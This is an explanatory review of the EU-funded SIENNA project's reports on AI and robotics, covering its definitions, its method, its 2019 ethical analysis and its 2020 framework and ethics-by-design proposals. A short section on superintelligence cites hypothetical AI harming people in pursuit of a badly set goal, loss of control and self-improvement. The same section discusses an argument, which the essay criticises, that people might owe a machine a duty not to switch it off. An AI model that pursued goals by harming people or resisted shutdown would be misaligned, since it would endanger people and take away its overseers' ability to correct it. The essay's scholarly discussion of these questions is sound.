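# The SIENNA project's reports on AI and robotics: technology review, ethical analysis and ethical framework

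## What SIENNA was and how it studied AI and robotics

SIENNA was a research project on the ethics of new technologies that ran from 1 October 2017 to 31 March 2021. The name stands for "Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact". The European Union funded it through Horizon 2020, its main research programme at the time, under grant number 741716. It covered three areas: human genomics (the study of people's complete genetic material), human enhancement (the use of technology to improve people's abilities), and AI and robotics.

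The project had eleven core partners and two associates, most of them in Europe and others in Brazil, China, South Africa, Japan and the United States. The University of Twente in the Netherlands coordinated it under the philosopher Philip Brey, and Trilateral Research, a British firm, was deputy coordinator. Twente and Trilateral jointly led the work on AI and robotics, and Philip Jansen of Twente was a lead author of the first two main reports in that area. According to Rodrigues, Broadhead and colleagues (2018), in *The consortium's methodological handbook*, the partners wanted to write an ethical framework for each area and then turn it into guidelines for research ethics committees, codes of conduct for researchers, and proposals for changing existing ethical and legal rules. They also wanted a method that others could reuse on other technologies.

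SIENNA's main work on AI and robotics is in three deliverables, the numbered reports in which an EU-funded project must submit its results to the European Commission. Each builds on the one before it. In *State-of-the-art Review*, Jansen, Broadhead and colleagues (April 2018) defined the two fields and described their technologies, uses and likely effects over the next twenty years. They deliberately drew no ethical conclusions. In *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies*, Jansen, Brey and colleagues (August 2019) used that description to identify the ethical issues, but did not take positions on them. Recommendations came in the third report, the ethical framework of April 2020.

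### What counts as AI, and what counts as a robot

In the 2018 review, Jansen and colleagues define AI as the science and engineering of machines with capabilities that count as intelligent by the standard of human intelligence. They define intelligence as a general cognitive ability that includes reasoning, solving problems, planning, understanding ideas, using language and learning.

They admit that this is not a consensus definition. Following Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, they sort rival definitions by whether AI is about thinking or acting, and by whether the benchmark is human performance or ideal rationality, meaning the choice of whichever action has the best expected outcome. They include both thinking and acting, because the field has tried both to understand intelligence and to build useful tools. They choose the human benchmark because people usually measure AI systems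 against human skills such as planning and communicating. The resulting definition describes a field rather than a kind of machine and sets no threshold, so it can't be used to decide whether a spam filter counts as AI. This looseness is tolerable in a broad survey.

SIENNA defines a robot as an electro-mechanical machine with sensors and actuators (motors and other parts that act on the surroundings). It can move, as a whole or in part, and it performs its intended tasks autonomously or semi-autonomously. AI and robotics overlap, but many AI systems have no body, and many robots run on simple fixed programs.

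Jansen and colleagues arrived at this wording by criticizing other definitions. They found some far too broad. If a robot is just a computer with sensors and actuators, then thermostats, coffee machines and smart speakers may all be robots, which few roboticists would accept. They found the 2012 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) too narrow. It defines a robot as an actuated mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that has a degree of autonomy and moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. They object to "programmable" because a robot's control system may use AI that nobody programmed explicitly, and to "two or more axes" because factories use many robots that move along only one.

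The replacement definition seems to classify the authors' own examples correctly. Its wording excludes a fully remote-controlled toy, because the toy makes no decisions for itself. It includes many drones, even those with a human pilot on the ground, because they avoid collisions or fly home on their own.

Printers are harder to classify. Jansen and colleagues rule them out, along with toasters and coffee machines, as simple stationary devices. But their definition includes machines that move only in part, as it must to cover a welding arm bolted to a factory floor. An ordinary office printer senses its paper, moves a print head and finishes the job without help, so it meets the definition if read literally. Jansen and colleagues then allow that 3D printers "arguably" count, although these are just as stationary. They seem to exclude the office printer because it feels obvious that it is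 not a robot, but nothing in the definition captures that feeling.

Remote-controlled machines are also a problem for the definition. It excludes machines that depend fully on a human operator, yet SIENNA lists tele-operated machines among the existing kinds of robot, and its 2019 analysis has a part on telerobotic systems. These problems matter little in a survey, where a doubtful case adds only a page or two. They would matter much more if a lawmaker used the definition to decide who must obey a rule.

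### Two kinds of autonomy

In the definition of a robot, Jansen and colleagues use "autonomy" in a sense taken from the robot ethicists Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey. A machine is autonomous in this sense if, once switched on, it can operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, at least in some areas of operation. This has little to do with what philosophers usually mean by autonomy, and it requires no understanding, values or sophistication. Jansen and colleagues give examples of autonomous or semi-autonomous behaviour ranging from packaging robots that repeat simple pre-programmed actions to cars that use computer vision and machine learning.

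Human autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons, and it should be protected. Machine autonomy is a design feature, and increasing either kind can reduce the other. The 2018 review's glossary defines "autonomy" only in the machine sense, but its introduction includes a warning that people who rely more on AI may lose some of their individual autonomy. In the 2019 analysis, Jansen and colleagues separate the two more clearly by treating "system autonomy" as one of the aims that AI developers pursue and discussing "autonomy and liberty" among the things that AI may put at risk.

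### The six steps

SIENNA used one method of ethical analysis for all three of its areas. Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven existing methods and built mainly on two: the ethical impact assessment framework from SATORI, an earlier EU project, and Brey's anticipatory technology ethics, which combines ethical analysis with forecasting. Brey, Jansen and Rodrigues had also worked on the SATORI framework, so the team was largely choosing its own earlier work.

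SIENNA had decent reasons for the choice. SATORI allowed for consulting outsiders, which Brey's anticipatory technology ethics did not, and Brey's method offered a clear way to break up a large field. The reviewers said SATORI's main weakness was that it gave no detailed instructions for using the different methods of ethical analysis, and that the main weakness of Brey's method was that it left unclear how to carry out an ethical evaluation. These weaknesses are nearly the same, and combining the two methods does not obviously fix them.

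The resulting approach has six steps. The handbook illustrates them with self-driving cars:

1. Specify the subject, aim and scope. Here the subject is the car's operating software, the aim is to find ethical issues in the decisions it makes, and the scope is road safety.
2. Describe the subject: what the software is for, how it works, and how people use such cars.
3. Identify stakeholders and impacts. The stakeholders include drivers, other road users, designers and sellers. The impacts include what happens when the software brakes or steers to avoid a collision.
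4. Identify the ethical issues. The software cannot avoid controversial choices about whose safety comes first, that of the people in the car or that of everyone else.
5. Analyse and evaluate those issues. This means setting out the values in conflict, comparing a utilitarian rule (least total harm) with one that favours the car's occupants, and perhaps judging between them.
6. Recommend, if the study calls for it. A recommendation might cover the design of the software or who is liable, or it might be that the benefits of such cars don't justify the harm.

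The order is not strict. A full description of a field like AI would never end, so the team expected to repeat steps two to four several times, using the ethical issues it found to decide which technologies to examine more closely.

When analysing a whole field, the analysts also work at three levels. The technology level covers the field and its basic techniques, the artefact level covers types of product, and the application level covers particular uses by particular people. Rodrigues and colleagues give an example of each: possible bias in machine learning, risks to privacy from social robots, and moral responsibility for the use of killer robots on the battlefield. The levels separate problems that come with a technique wherever it is used from those that arise only in one setting. The 2019 analysis follows these levels in its three main parts.

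To describe AI and robotics in step two, Jansen and colleagues used the technical literature and consulted experts in the field. To identify plausible future developments, they consulted the same experts and used existing foresight studies, which are systematic attempts to work out where a technology may be heading. They identified stakeholders and impacts from literature, consultation and further foresight work. In steps four and five, they drew on their own ethical reasoning, the published ethics literature and more consultation. They left step six to a later report.

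The handbook by Rodrigues and colleagues addresses an objection to relying so heavily on foresight. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel had argued that new technologies develop too unpredictably for anyone to anticipate their ethical problems, and that society should treat their introduction as an experiment and set conditions for running it responsibly. The handbook calls this approach promising for projects that can avoid speculation, but replies that fields still taking shape require at least some. That is fair, but it shows only that speculation is necessary, not that it is reliable. Rodrigues and colleagues concede, citing a 2017 literature review, that no single foresight method seems to rest on a robust and coherent foundation.

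### What the authors later changed or found wanting

Near the end of the project, the team published a revised method in *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies* (Brey, King and colleagues, 2021). It has seven steps, one more than the handbook. Dividing the subject into levels is now a separate step, right after choosing the subject, aim and scope. The old fifth step is now limited to analysis, meaning an attempt to understand an issue and the possible ways of resolving it. Moral evaluation has moved from that step to an optional last step, which also covers recommendation. These changes mostly matched what the team was already doing, since the 2019 analysis had not included moral evaluation.

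Brey and colleagues call AI and robotics the most elaborate and successful application of their approach, and say that the team applied it faithfully. But by their own account, the 2018 review did not complete the preparatory steps it was supposed to cover, and the 2019 team had to do "remedial work". Nobody had specified the aim of the ethical analysis, which belongs to step one, until the description was finished. This was probably because the team submitted the review on 13 April 2018, before it submitted the handbook on 30 April. The delay seems to have done little harm, because the aim turned out to be a survey of all the major issues, and the description was broad enough to suit it.

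The last step changed more. The team had planned to write general ethics guidelines for AI and robotics, but during 2019 three prominent bodies published their own: the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) and the IEEE (a professional association of engineers). After consulting stakeholders, the SIENNA team concluded that another set would not be a good idea. It worked instead on ways to put ethical guidance into practice, such as ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into each stage of a system's development. This was probably a sensible use of the money, but it left open whether SIENNA's own analysis would have led to the same guidelines as the other three.

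There is some reason to doubt that the method would have settled the matter. When Brey and colleagues return to the self-driving car, their sample judgement places moral, or at least legal, responsibility on the designers, whereas the handbook's placed moral responsibility on the owner. Both only illustrate what an analyst might conclude, so they don't contradict each other. But they follow from nearly the same steps, and neither text contains an argument that would decide between them. Brey and colleagues describe their method as neutral between moral theories, and because of that neutrality, the steps make an analyst thorough but don't determine the conclusion.

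Although SIENNA's full name includes "stakeholder-informed", the authors are most critical of how they used public opinion. The project surveyed 11,000 people by telephone, 1,000 in each of 11 countries, and held one-day panels of 60 citizens in five countries. The surveys and panels took a quarter of the budget. Kantar Public, the polling company that ran them, advised against asking people directly about ethics because many would not follow the questions. The team asked indirect questions instead, but found the answers hard to connect to the analysis. Many project members also thought one day was too short to discuss three technologies meaningfully.

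There was also a more basic disagreement about what the answers were for. Some argued that ethical conclusions should be compatible with citizens' values and guided by them, but very few ended up defending that view. Most treated public opinion as one input among several, alongside published ethics, expert opinion and existing guidelines. They never worked out how much weight to give it, and Brey and colleagues admit that the project used the results in "an ad hoc way". Experts and organised stakeholders still had a real part in the AI work. Brey and colleagues now think that, for ordinary citizens, longer panels and regular meetings during the project might have worked better than costly surveys.

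Their other main regret concerns the forecasting. Brey and colleagues write that the approach relies heavily on foresight and impact assessment and draws too little on science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. They see a risk of technological determinism, in which an analyst starts to treat a technology as developing along its own path and then affecting people, and overlooks how much people's choices alter that path.

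## The 2019 analysis: autonomy, privacy, responsibility, bias and employment

The 2019 analysis is a survey of almost two hundred pages. Jansen and colleagues wanted it to cover every major ethical issue that AI and robotics raise now or might raise within twenty years, with a focus on the next five to ten years. They read the literature, interviewed technical experts and held two workshops in 2019, in London and Uppsala, with about twenty participants each. Where the literature was thin, they used checklists of ethical questions.

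### How the three levels work

The analysis has one part for each level in SIENNA's method. The part on technology in general covers the aims of AI and robotics, such as greater efficiency; their techniques, such as machine learning and robot sensing; and the risks common to most uses.

The part on products covers seven types of AI system: intelligent agents, knowledge-based systems, computer vision, language processing, systems that detect or simulate emotion, data analytics, and AI embedded in household devices. It also covers ten types of robot: humanoid robots, social robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, remotely operated robots, exoskeletons, robots with biological parts or functions, swarms, microrobots, and robots that work alongside people. The part on applications covers thirteen domains for AI and ten for robotics, then groups of people by gender, ethnicity, age, disability, education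 and income.

The same machine can therefore appear in several parts of the analysis. One example is a robot with a camera, a microphone and a friendly face that looks after an old woman in a care home. Under robot sensing, Jansen and colleagues point out that cameras and microphones may collect data indiscriminately, so the robot may film her when she would not want it to or record a private conversation. Even an accelerometer, which only measures movement, might help to identify someone when combined with other data. These concerns come from the hardware, so they would apply equally to a robot in a warehouse.

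At the product level, a robot's friendly face matters because people may tell a humanlike robot things they would not tell an ordinary computer. Older people, children and people with cognitive disabilities seem less likely to sense that something about the robot is off. The analysis considers some of these risks lower for social robots that look less human. A rule about when the camera may run would not prevent these disclosures, because people volunteer the information.

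Healthcare also raises the issue of patient confidentiality, which care staff already have a duty to protect and which a robot could undermine by sending recordings to its manufacturer. For the elderly, the authors list privacy again, along with false expectations about a robot's social abilities, patronising treatment and the loss of human company. The false expectations also matter for privacy, since someone who thinks of the robot as a friend is more likely to confide in it.

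The levels separate causes well, and different people control each cause. An engineer chooses the sensors, a designer chooses the face, and the care home decides who sees the data. But the levels also lead to repetition, and the question of who has access to a robot's data comes up with little change under robot control, the general risks of robotics, humanoid robots and drones. A reader who looks up only one entry will also miss part of the problem.

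### Human autonomy

Jansen and colleagues set two conditions for human autonomy. People must decide on the basis of their own values and desires, which they would endorse on reflection and hold without manipulation or coercion. They must also be able to act competently on those desires, which takes rational thought and self-control. Liberty, by contrast, is mainly freedom from outside constraint. Nelson Mandela kept his autonomy in prison, although he had very little liberty there. The emperor Caligula could do whatever he liked but was too paranoid and narcissistic to count as autonomous.

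AI can reduce people's autonomy by making decisions for them without their consent, and it can do so even when it only gives advice. Doctors will find it hard to overrule a diagnostic system that their hospital expects them to consult and that everyone considers reliable. AI can also influence people's desires, through advertising matched to their personalities, recommendations that reinforce their existing tastes, or apps designed to be addictive. It threatens liberty when it restricts people directly, as automated censorship does, or when it helps a government or employer decide whom to restrict.

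AI could also strengthen autonomy. A system that takes over trivial decisions leaves people more time for important ones, and AI might help them correct their biases or control their impulses. The authors think that constant nudging, which steers people's choices without forbidding any, may well limit autonomy, but that nudges towards healthy choices may strengthen it in the long run.

The 2019 analysis's definition of autonomy could settle many of these cases. A well-timed reminder helps a smoker who wants to quit act on a desire she endorses, but if she doesn't want to quit, it serves somebody else's aim, even if it is good for her health. The analysis doesn't apply this test, so it seems to count healthy nudges as good for autonomy simply because health is good.

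In the part on robots, "autonomy" means self-sufficiency rather than acting on one's own reasons. The worry there is that people will come to depend on robots as they already depend on electricity.

### Privacy

Jansen and colleagues note that human rights treaties protect privacy and that many people value it as a means to other goods, such as freedom, democracy and friendship. They don't settle on one definition of privacy, but they concentrate on information about people: their data and images, communications, behaviour and location, thoughts and feelings, and associations.

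AI threatens this kind of privacy partly because many machine learning systems need a lot of data. It can also track individuals across places and devices, and it can sometimes identify people in anonymised data. Most of this happens without people seeing it. Fear of being watched can have a chilling effect, where people stop exercising their rights, for example by staying away from a protest.

Inference is probably the hardest problem. The 2019 analysis cites a Stanford algorithm that predicts a neighbourhood's political leanings from the cars on its streets. Asking for consent before collecting personal data would not help much here, because the cars are in public view and the residents need not have disclosed any political opinion.

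Differential privacy, which the authors describe in their section on machine learning, would not help much either. It ensures that an analysis gives nearly the same result whether or not any one person's data are included. But a pattern learned from other people's data can still reveal something about her.

The authors' argument against strong privacy protection is that many of the most promising techniques would perform worse under it. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may therefore have to balance privacy against economic growth and better health. This is a fair point, but the authors don't reply to it. They had just described privacy as a right, so they could have added that many people who believe in rights would deny that extra growth justifies overriding one.

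### Justice, fairness and bias

Justice here mostly means distributive justice, the fair allocation of goods that a society can distribute. Jansen and colleagues use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary social goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which any rational person would want whatever their plans in life. Discrimination means denying people opportunities, or treating them worse than others, solely because of characteristics such as race, gender or disability.

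AI can be unfair without containing a biased algorithm. Some people can't afford a system or can't use its interface. Financial planning software may assume that its users have secure jobs and investments, which makes it less useful to everyone else. The 2019 analysis calls this functional bias. Even an unbiased system that everyone can use may shift jobs or power from some groups to others. Algorithmic bias has received by far the most attention, as the analysis points out, so it's useful to have these other problems set out.

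The 2019 analysis traces algorithmic bias to the data, to developers' choices and to feedback between a system and the world. Its example of feedback is a program that predicts where crimes will happen. The police send more officers to the places it picks, and those officers record offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The new records then seem to confirm the prediction, even if other areas have just as much unreported crime. Removing race from the data would not reliably prevent discrimination, since a home address can stand in for race.

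Human decision-makers are biased too, and a well-designed AI system might be fairer than the person it replaces, but it's hard to tell without deciding what counts as fair. The 2019 analysis notes that improving a system's overall accuracy can leave one group with more errors than others. It doesn't say whether fairness then requires equal error rates or the fewest errors overall.

### Responsibility and accountability

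Jansen and colleagues define algorithmic accountability as assigning responsibility for an algorithm and its effects on society, together with some way of compensating people for harm. Their main worry is the "responsibility gap", an idea from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. The argument is that people are responsible for harm only if they had some control over what caused it, and that control requires understanding. On this view, nobody controls a deep learning system or is responsible for what it does, because nobody understands how it reaches its results.

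People who don't understand a system may still be able to control it. A dog's owner can't read the dog's mind but can keep it on a lead, and people blame owners who don't. Similarly, developers can test an opaque system, restrict where it runs and switch it off. There may well be a responsibility gap when a system makes a particular mistake that nobody could have foreseen, but it's much harder to see one in the decision to release a system known to make such mistakes.

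In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot mistook a white truck for clear sky, and its driver died in the crash. Tesla had warned drivers to stay ready to take over. The 2019 analysis uses the case to illustrate excessive trust in AI, but the case is also relevant to responsibility. The analysis raises the question of whether to blame the company, the staff who failed to catch the error, the driver, all of them or none in a similar imaginary crash. In the Tesla case, the company and the driver each had some control, so the difficulty seems to be dividing the responsibility between them.

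Philosophers disagree about how to respond to the responsibility gap. Some treat learning systems as mere tools, so that all responsibility stays with people. Some would give the systems a kind of responsibility, and others would spread it across a network of people and machines. The 2019 analysis finds no consensus and doesn't endorse any of these positions.

They do acknowledge that requiring AI systems to be understandable might reduce accuracy, conflict with developers' intellectual property rights or limit the use of neural networks. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors add that this requirement may hold machines to a standard that people could not meet. For example, we accept a judge's stated reasons without asking what was going on in the judge's brain.

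### Mass unemployment

Under this heading, Jansen and colleagues are mainly concerned with a lasting shortage of low- and middle-skilled jobs that leaves many people unable to find work or to qualify for anything else. They write that automation "will inevitably lead to job losses", but the forecasts they collect disagree widely about the scale:

- Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of jobs in the United States at risk in 2013.
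- A study for the OECD covering 32 countries found that 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%, and that another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%.
- McKinsey estimated that automation could displace an average of 15% of jobs across 46 countries by 2030, with a range from almost zero to 30%.
- PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that machines could do between 22% and 44% of jobs by the 2030s, depending on the country.

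The 2019 analysis adds the two OECD figures together and wrongly says that the total, 46%, matches Frey and Osborne's 47%. Frey and Osborne counted only jobs with a probability of automation above 70%, so the comparable OECD figure is 14%.

Elsewhere the authors cite the PricewaterhouseCoopers study for "overall job losses" of around 30%, although it estimated how many jobs machines could do. Whether employers replace people also depends on wages and the cost of machines. The authors themselves note that higher productivity can lower prices and create work elsewhere.

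The forecasts also conflict on whether men or women are more at risk of losing their jobs. One American study found a slightly higher risk for men (43%, against 40% for women) because more men work in manufacturing, transport and construction. The World Economic Forum found that women held 57% of the jobs at risk of disruption. The authors describe both results, but their executive summary mentions only the possible harm to women.

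The ethical discussion is stronger. Work gives people recognition and self-esteem as well as an income, so unemployment benefits can't fully replace it. The analysis interprets the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as giving people a right to take up available work, but not a guarantee that there will be any. The European Social Charter goes further by committing states to keep employment as high and stable as possible.

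The 2019 analysis also discusses an argument that permanent unemployment caused by automation would violate the right to work, because there would be enough work and employers would be choosing to give it to machines. It calls this argument controversial, and the reasoning does seem too broad. Employers also chose to bring in power looms, and few people think that this violated anyone's rights. The argument would therefore have to rest on the unemployment being permanent.

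The part on robots has a single paragraph on unemployment, in which the authors write that many worries about it are exaggerated, given how much work machines are actually taking over and how quickly. The part on AI has more than four pages on it, and there they treat it as a serious possibility. The difference makes it hard to tell how worried they are.

### Superintelligence and machine rights

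The 2019 analysis spends about half a page on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual task. Jansen and colleagues kept it short because many experts thought neither was likely within twenty years, for which they cite five interviews of their own. In a footnote, they also cite a larger survey in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. SIENNA's twenty years ran to 2039, but someone who gives even odds for the 2040s presumably sees a fair chance of it happening sooner, so their own evidence justified a longer discussion.

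The analysis raises four possibilities about such systems. They might be conscious and suffer, or make people obsolete in much of the economy. They might pursue badly designed goals, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that is willing to kill people who get in the way of making paperclips. Or they might improve themselves repeatedly, with consequences that are very hard to predict. The part on robots adds short entries on loss of control, human obsolescence and robot rights.

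The fullest argument about machine rights is in a section on machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines. A machine that reasons about ethics and monitors itself might seem to have intentions, and people might then grant it the status of a moral agent, something that bears moral responsibility. All moral agents are also moral patients, beings whose interests count. So people might have duties to the machine, such as not switching it off, and might even have to let it vote.

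This argument bases a claim about what a machine is on how it looks. People who treat a machine as an agent only because it resembles one may be wrong, and their error doesn't give the machine interests. In their section on humanoid robots, the authors themselves warn against blaming or trusting a machine because it seems human.

### The debate in twelve countries

SIENNA's partners also studied how people discussed these issues in the United States, China, Brazil and South Africa, and in eight countries that then belonged to the EU: Britain, Spain, France, Greece, Germany, Sweden, Poland and the Netherlands. Each partner was asked for national surveys of law and of ethical codes, according to *Ethics and Governance AI and Robotics* (2021), a page by Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, the project's American partner.

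To study the debate, the partners searched Google Scholar for academic articles and ordinary Google for popular ones, using a shared list of keywords that they could translate or adapt. They included only work published since 2000 by authors in the country under study and about that country's situation. Each partner analysed at most twenty academic and twenty popular articles.

Jansen and colleagues report a broad academic debate in China, Germany and the United States, a more modest one in France, and little in seven other countries. They don't place the Netherlands in any of these groups. Defence, medicine, transport and the workplace received the most attention, and justice, privacy and safety were perhaps the most common concerns. Popular media mostly covered the same topics but gave slightly more attention to the economy. About half the Brazilian academic articles concerned children's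 education, and South African writers worried that AI would widen existing inequalities and move jobs to richer countries.

These results are weak evidence about national attitudes. Britain counts as a country with little debate largely because its academics write for an international audience, so their work failed the test of local relevance. In Sweden, the academic sources were all student theses, and the media analysis used six articles. The authors conclude that there was substantial media debate in every country except possibly Poland, but their tables show that nobody analysed the French media.

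They acknowledge that they lacked the time for a proper comparison and found few of the new ethical issues they had hoped for. The study therefore had little influence on the rest of the analysis.

### The decision to withhold moral judgement

In the abstract, Jansen and colleagues say that they tried to avoid making moral judgements or proposing solutions, but they sometimes do both. They call lasting mass unemployment "clearly undesirable" and say that European states have a strong obligation to address it. They also describe more diverse design teams as a priority and suggest considering a ban on psychographic modelling, which uses people's personalities and values to target messages at them. Some of these lapses improve the analysis. For instance, after weighing the arguments about transparency, they conclude that a program that recommends prison sentences needs to be more transparent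 than one that moves a pet robot, which is more helpful than another list of considerations.

Even without such lapses, the survey could not have been neutral. Calling something a bias or a harm implies that it counts against a technology, and somebody had to decide which effects were ethical issues. The authors also don't rank the issues, which range from oil leaking from a robot's gripper in a food factory to autonomous weapons. Readers will probably judge an issue's importance by the number of pages it gets, which would make unemployment far more important than superintelligence, though the authors never argue that it is.

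Jansen and colleagues reply that verdicts belong to the next report, which they promised would contain "considered moral judgments" on the issues they had analysed. It's reasonable to describe a dispute before trying to settle it, and people who disagree about the answers can still use the description. But the reply works only if the next report contains those judgments. The stated purpose of SIENNA's *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics* is to propose methods and procedures for following ethical principles, which is different from deciding what is right on each issue.

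## The 2020 framework and how it compares with other guidelines

SIENNA's 2020 framework contains few of the moral judgements promised in the 2019 analysis. Philip Brey and his co-authors identify the groups that influence AI and robotics, list methods each group could use to follow ethical principles, and briefly discuss how to get people to use these methods. They think principles alone achieve little. Developers may agree with all the principles on a list and still not follow them, because they have no training in ethics, don't know how to turn a principle into a design decision, or get no support from their managers.

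The first version also had a long part on ethics by design, which the team removed in December 2020 because it was due to appear in a later report. The revised version is only 24 pages long, and its introduction still describes the removed part.

### Where the values come from

SIENNA did not write its own principles. Some of its authors had also worked on a study for SHERPA, another EU-funded project on the ethics of AI. The study compared the 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, the OECD and the IEEE, and found nine shared principles: privacy, autonomy, freedom, dignity, safety and security, fairness, accountability, well-being and transparency. The SIENNA team thought that the Chinese government's guidelines largely reflected the same nine.

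Because the EU funded the project, the team adopted the Expert Group's version, with minor changes. Under its seven requirements, AI systems should leave people in control, be safe and technically reliable, protect privacy and handle data well, be open to scrutiny, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for what they do.

But it's much easier to agree on the word "fairness" than on what fairness requires, so the agreement between the guidelines doesn't answer most of the hard questions in the 2019 analysis.

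### What the framework proposes, and for whom

The framework covers six groups: developers; organisations that support them, such as funders and trade associations; organisations that use AI and robots; governments and standards bodies; educators and the media; and civil society organisations and the general public. These are its main proposals:

- Developers should use ethics by design, research ethics guidelines, professional codes, and ethical impact assessment, which tries to identify a technology's ethical problems in advance.
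- Organisations that use AI need separate guidelines, because they face different questions, such as whether to use a system at all and how to stop people from misusing it.
- Companies should make ethics part of their management. One requirement, which the team took from SHERPA, is to appoint "ethics leaders" at every level, including the board.
- Standards bodies should turn ethical requirements into precise standards that leave little room for interpretation. Outside certifiers can then check whether a product or company meets them.
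- Universities should probably make an ethics course compulsory for AI and robotics students, and the media should help the public to understand the technology.
- Governments should step in with policies and laws if nobody else takes responsibility for developing an important method.

Much of this is only an outline. The team doesn't write the professional codes or the guidelines for end users. It gives governments a list of eight decisions, including whether to put ethical guidelines into law and whether to introduce new rules for lethal autonomous weapons, but doesn't recommend any answers. It leaves its legal proposals to a separate report.

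SIENNA also proposes no methods for civil society organisations or the general public, on the grounds that their role is often more indirect. This omission is odd because the project's full name includes "stakeholder-informed".

### How ethics by design works

Ethics by design is the most developed of these methods. It grew out of value-sensitive design, which computer scientists and engineers have used since the early 1990s. It adds ethical checks to whatever process a development team already follows, so that the team finds problems while they are still easy to fix.

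SIENNA built on an earlier version from SHERPA. *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, by Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, fitted that version to CRISP-DM, the "cross-industry standard process for data mining", which many teams use to build systems that learn from data. CRISP-DM has six phases, and teams can return to an earlier phase when they need to.

In each phase, the team compares its plans with the ethical requirements. If they are compatible, the team continues. If they conflict, the team changes the plans where it can and ends the project if the conflict is unavoidable. If the comparison is inconclusive, the team proceeds cautiously and keeps checking.

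As an illustration, suppose a company wants software to rank applicants for engineering jobs and plans to train it on ten years of its own hiring records. The company is invented, but the checks follow the SHERPA guidelines:

1. Business understanding: The team decides what the software is for. The company wants people who resemble its best engineers, most of whom are men, so the goal itself could disadvantage women. The team changes the goal to finding people who can do particular tasks well.
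2. Data understanding: The team examines the records and finds very few women. It can't assume that patterns among the men also hold for women, so it looks for more data.
3. Data preparation: The team plans to delete incomplete work histories. This might remove many people who took time off to raise children, so it first checks whose records would disappear.
4. Modelling: The team builds the model and finds that it treats unbroken employment as a sign of commitment. That assumption doesn't hold for everyone, so the team removes it.
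5. Evaluation: The team compares the results for different groups and asks people inside and outside the company to review them. It also checks that applicants with disabilities can use the system.
6. Deployment: The team tells recruiters how often the software makes mistakes and warns them not to rely on it too heavily. Rejected applicants get a way to complain and have mistakes put right.

These checks would probably catch several problems that a team in a hurry would miss. The first check matters most here because better data would not have fixed a bad goal. The summary table in the SHERPA guidelines marks bias as an issue only from the second phase, although one of the detailed requirements covers it in the first.

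The checks are less helpful when the team has to decide what is fair. Suppose the evaluation shows that the software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, and that closing the gap would cause more mistakes overall. Brey and colleagues tell developers to look for harmful bias and avoid it if possible, but they don't say how large a gap is acceptable or how much accuracy to give up. They refer readers to forthcoming IEEE and ISO standards for more detailed procedures.

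The guidelines contain 74 numbered requirements, some of which add little to the principles. Requirement 17, for example, is to ensure "the accuracy, reliability, and effectiveness of the system". The authors say that ethics officers and managers can use the guidelines, but that developers may need training first.

Other development methods need different arrangements. Agile teams work in short cycles, each ending with a version they can test. They can repeat the ethical checks in every cycle and fix a problem in the next one, but they may release a product before anyone has thought through its effects. The SHERPA guidelines have only about a page on Agile, and their advice for the development phase is little more than to keep ethical values in mind.

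SIENNA extended the approach to Agile and to the V-Model, which pairs each stage of specification and design with a later stage of testing. The V-Model seems well suited to ethics by design because a team that writes a fairness requirement at the start must also plan a test for it.

### Comparison with other guidelines

The three sets of guidelines that the SIENNA team compared differ more in their audience and level of detail than in their values:

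| | SIENNA's 2020 framework | Expert Group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* | IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* | OECD's AI principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Six groups, though it has no methods for the public | Everyone involved with AI | Mainly designers and developers, with a chapter on policy | Everyone involved with AI, with separate advice for governments |
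| Which values? | The Expert Group's seven requirements | Seven requirements | Eight principles, including human rights and well-being | Five principles, including fairness and transparency |
| How far does it turn them into procedures? | Ethics by design for three development methods, in the first version | A range of technical and organisational methods, and a list of questions for self-assessment | Advice on research and design, with 13 standards in development | Very little |
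| What about robots? | It names them throughout but has few rules specific to them | It treats them as a form of AI system | It covers them as "autonomous and intelligent systems" | It covers them only as AI systems |
| What force does it have? | None | Voluntary | Voluntary, with plans for certification | Not legally binding, but governments have endorsed it |

SIENNA's main advantage was its detailed procedures. The Expert Group had already recommended ethics by design as one method among many, and SIENNA worked out what a team should do at each stage. The IEEE was probably SIENNA's closest competitor, since it was writing its own standard for ethics by design and planned to certify products against its standards.

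The framework is weaker on robots. CRISP-DM is a process for data projects, so it is of little use to the makers of a packaging robot that repeats fixed movements, even though SIENNA's definition of a robot includes such machines.

SIENNA's own survey of ethics codes, *Survey of REC approaches and codes for Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* (Tambornino, Lanzerath and colleagues, 2018), had found more specific guidance in 26 recommendations on robotics that the French research ethics board CERNA published in 2014. Six of them concern robots that imitate living things or interact emotionally with people. The SHERPA guidelines come closest to these six, requiring developers to check whether a system encourages unwanted attachment and to make clear that it has no feelings.

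The survey also includes a code that takes positions on difficult questions, issued in 2017 by a German government commission on self-driving cars. It gives protecting people priority over protecting property, and forbids choosing between people by age or gender in an unavoidable accident. Designers can follow these rules even if people disagree with them. The SIENNA framework has no comparable rules, although the project had used self-driving cars to illustrate its method.

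For the survey, partners in 13 countries searched for professional codes, advice from ethics bodies and guidance on writing research ethics protocols, which set out how a study will deal with ethical problems. Trilateral Research also analysed 15 international codes, in which the most common values were safety, health and well-being, and privacy. Most of the codes were voluntary, and some had no means of monitoring or enforcement.

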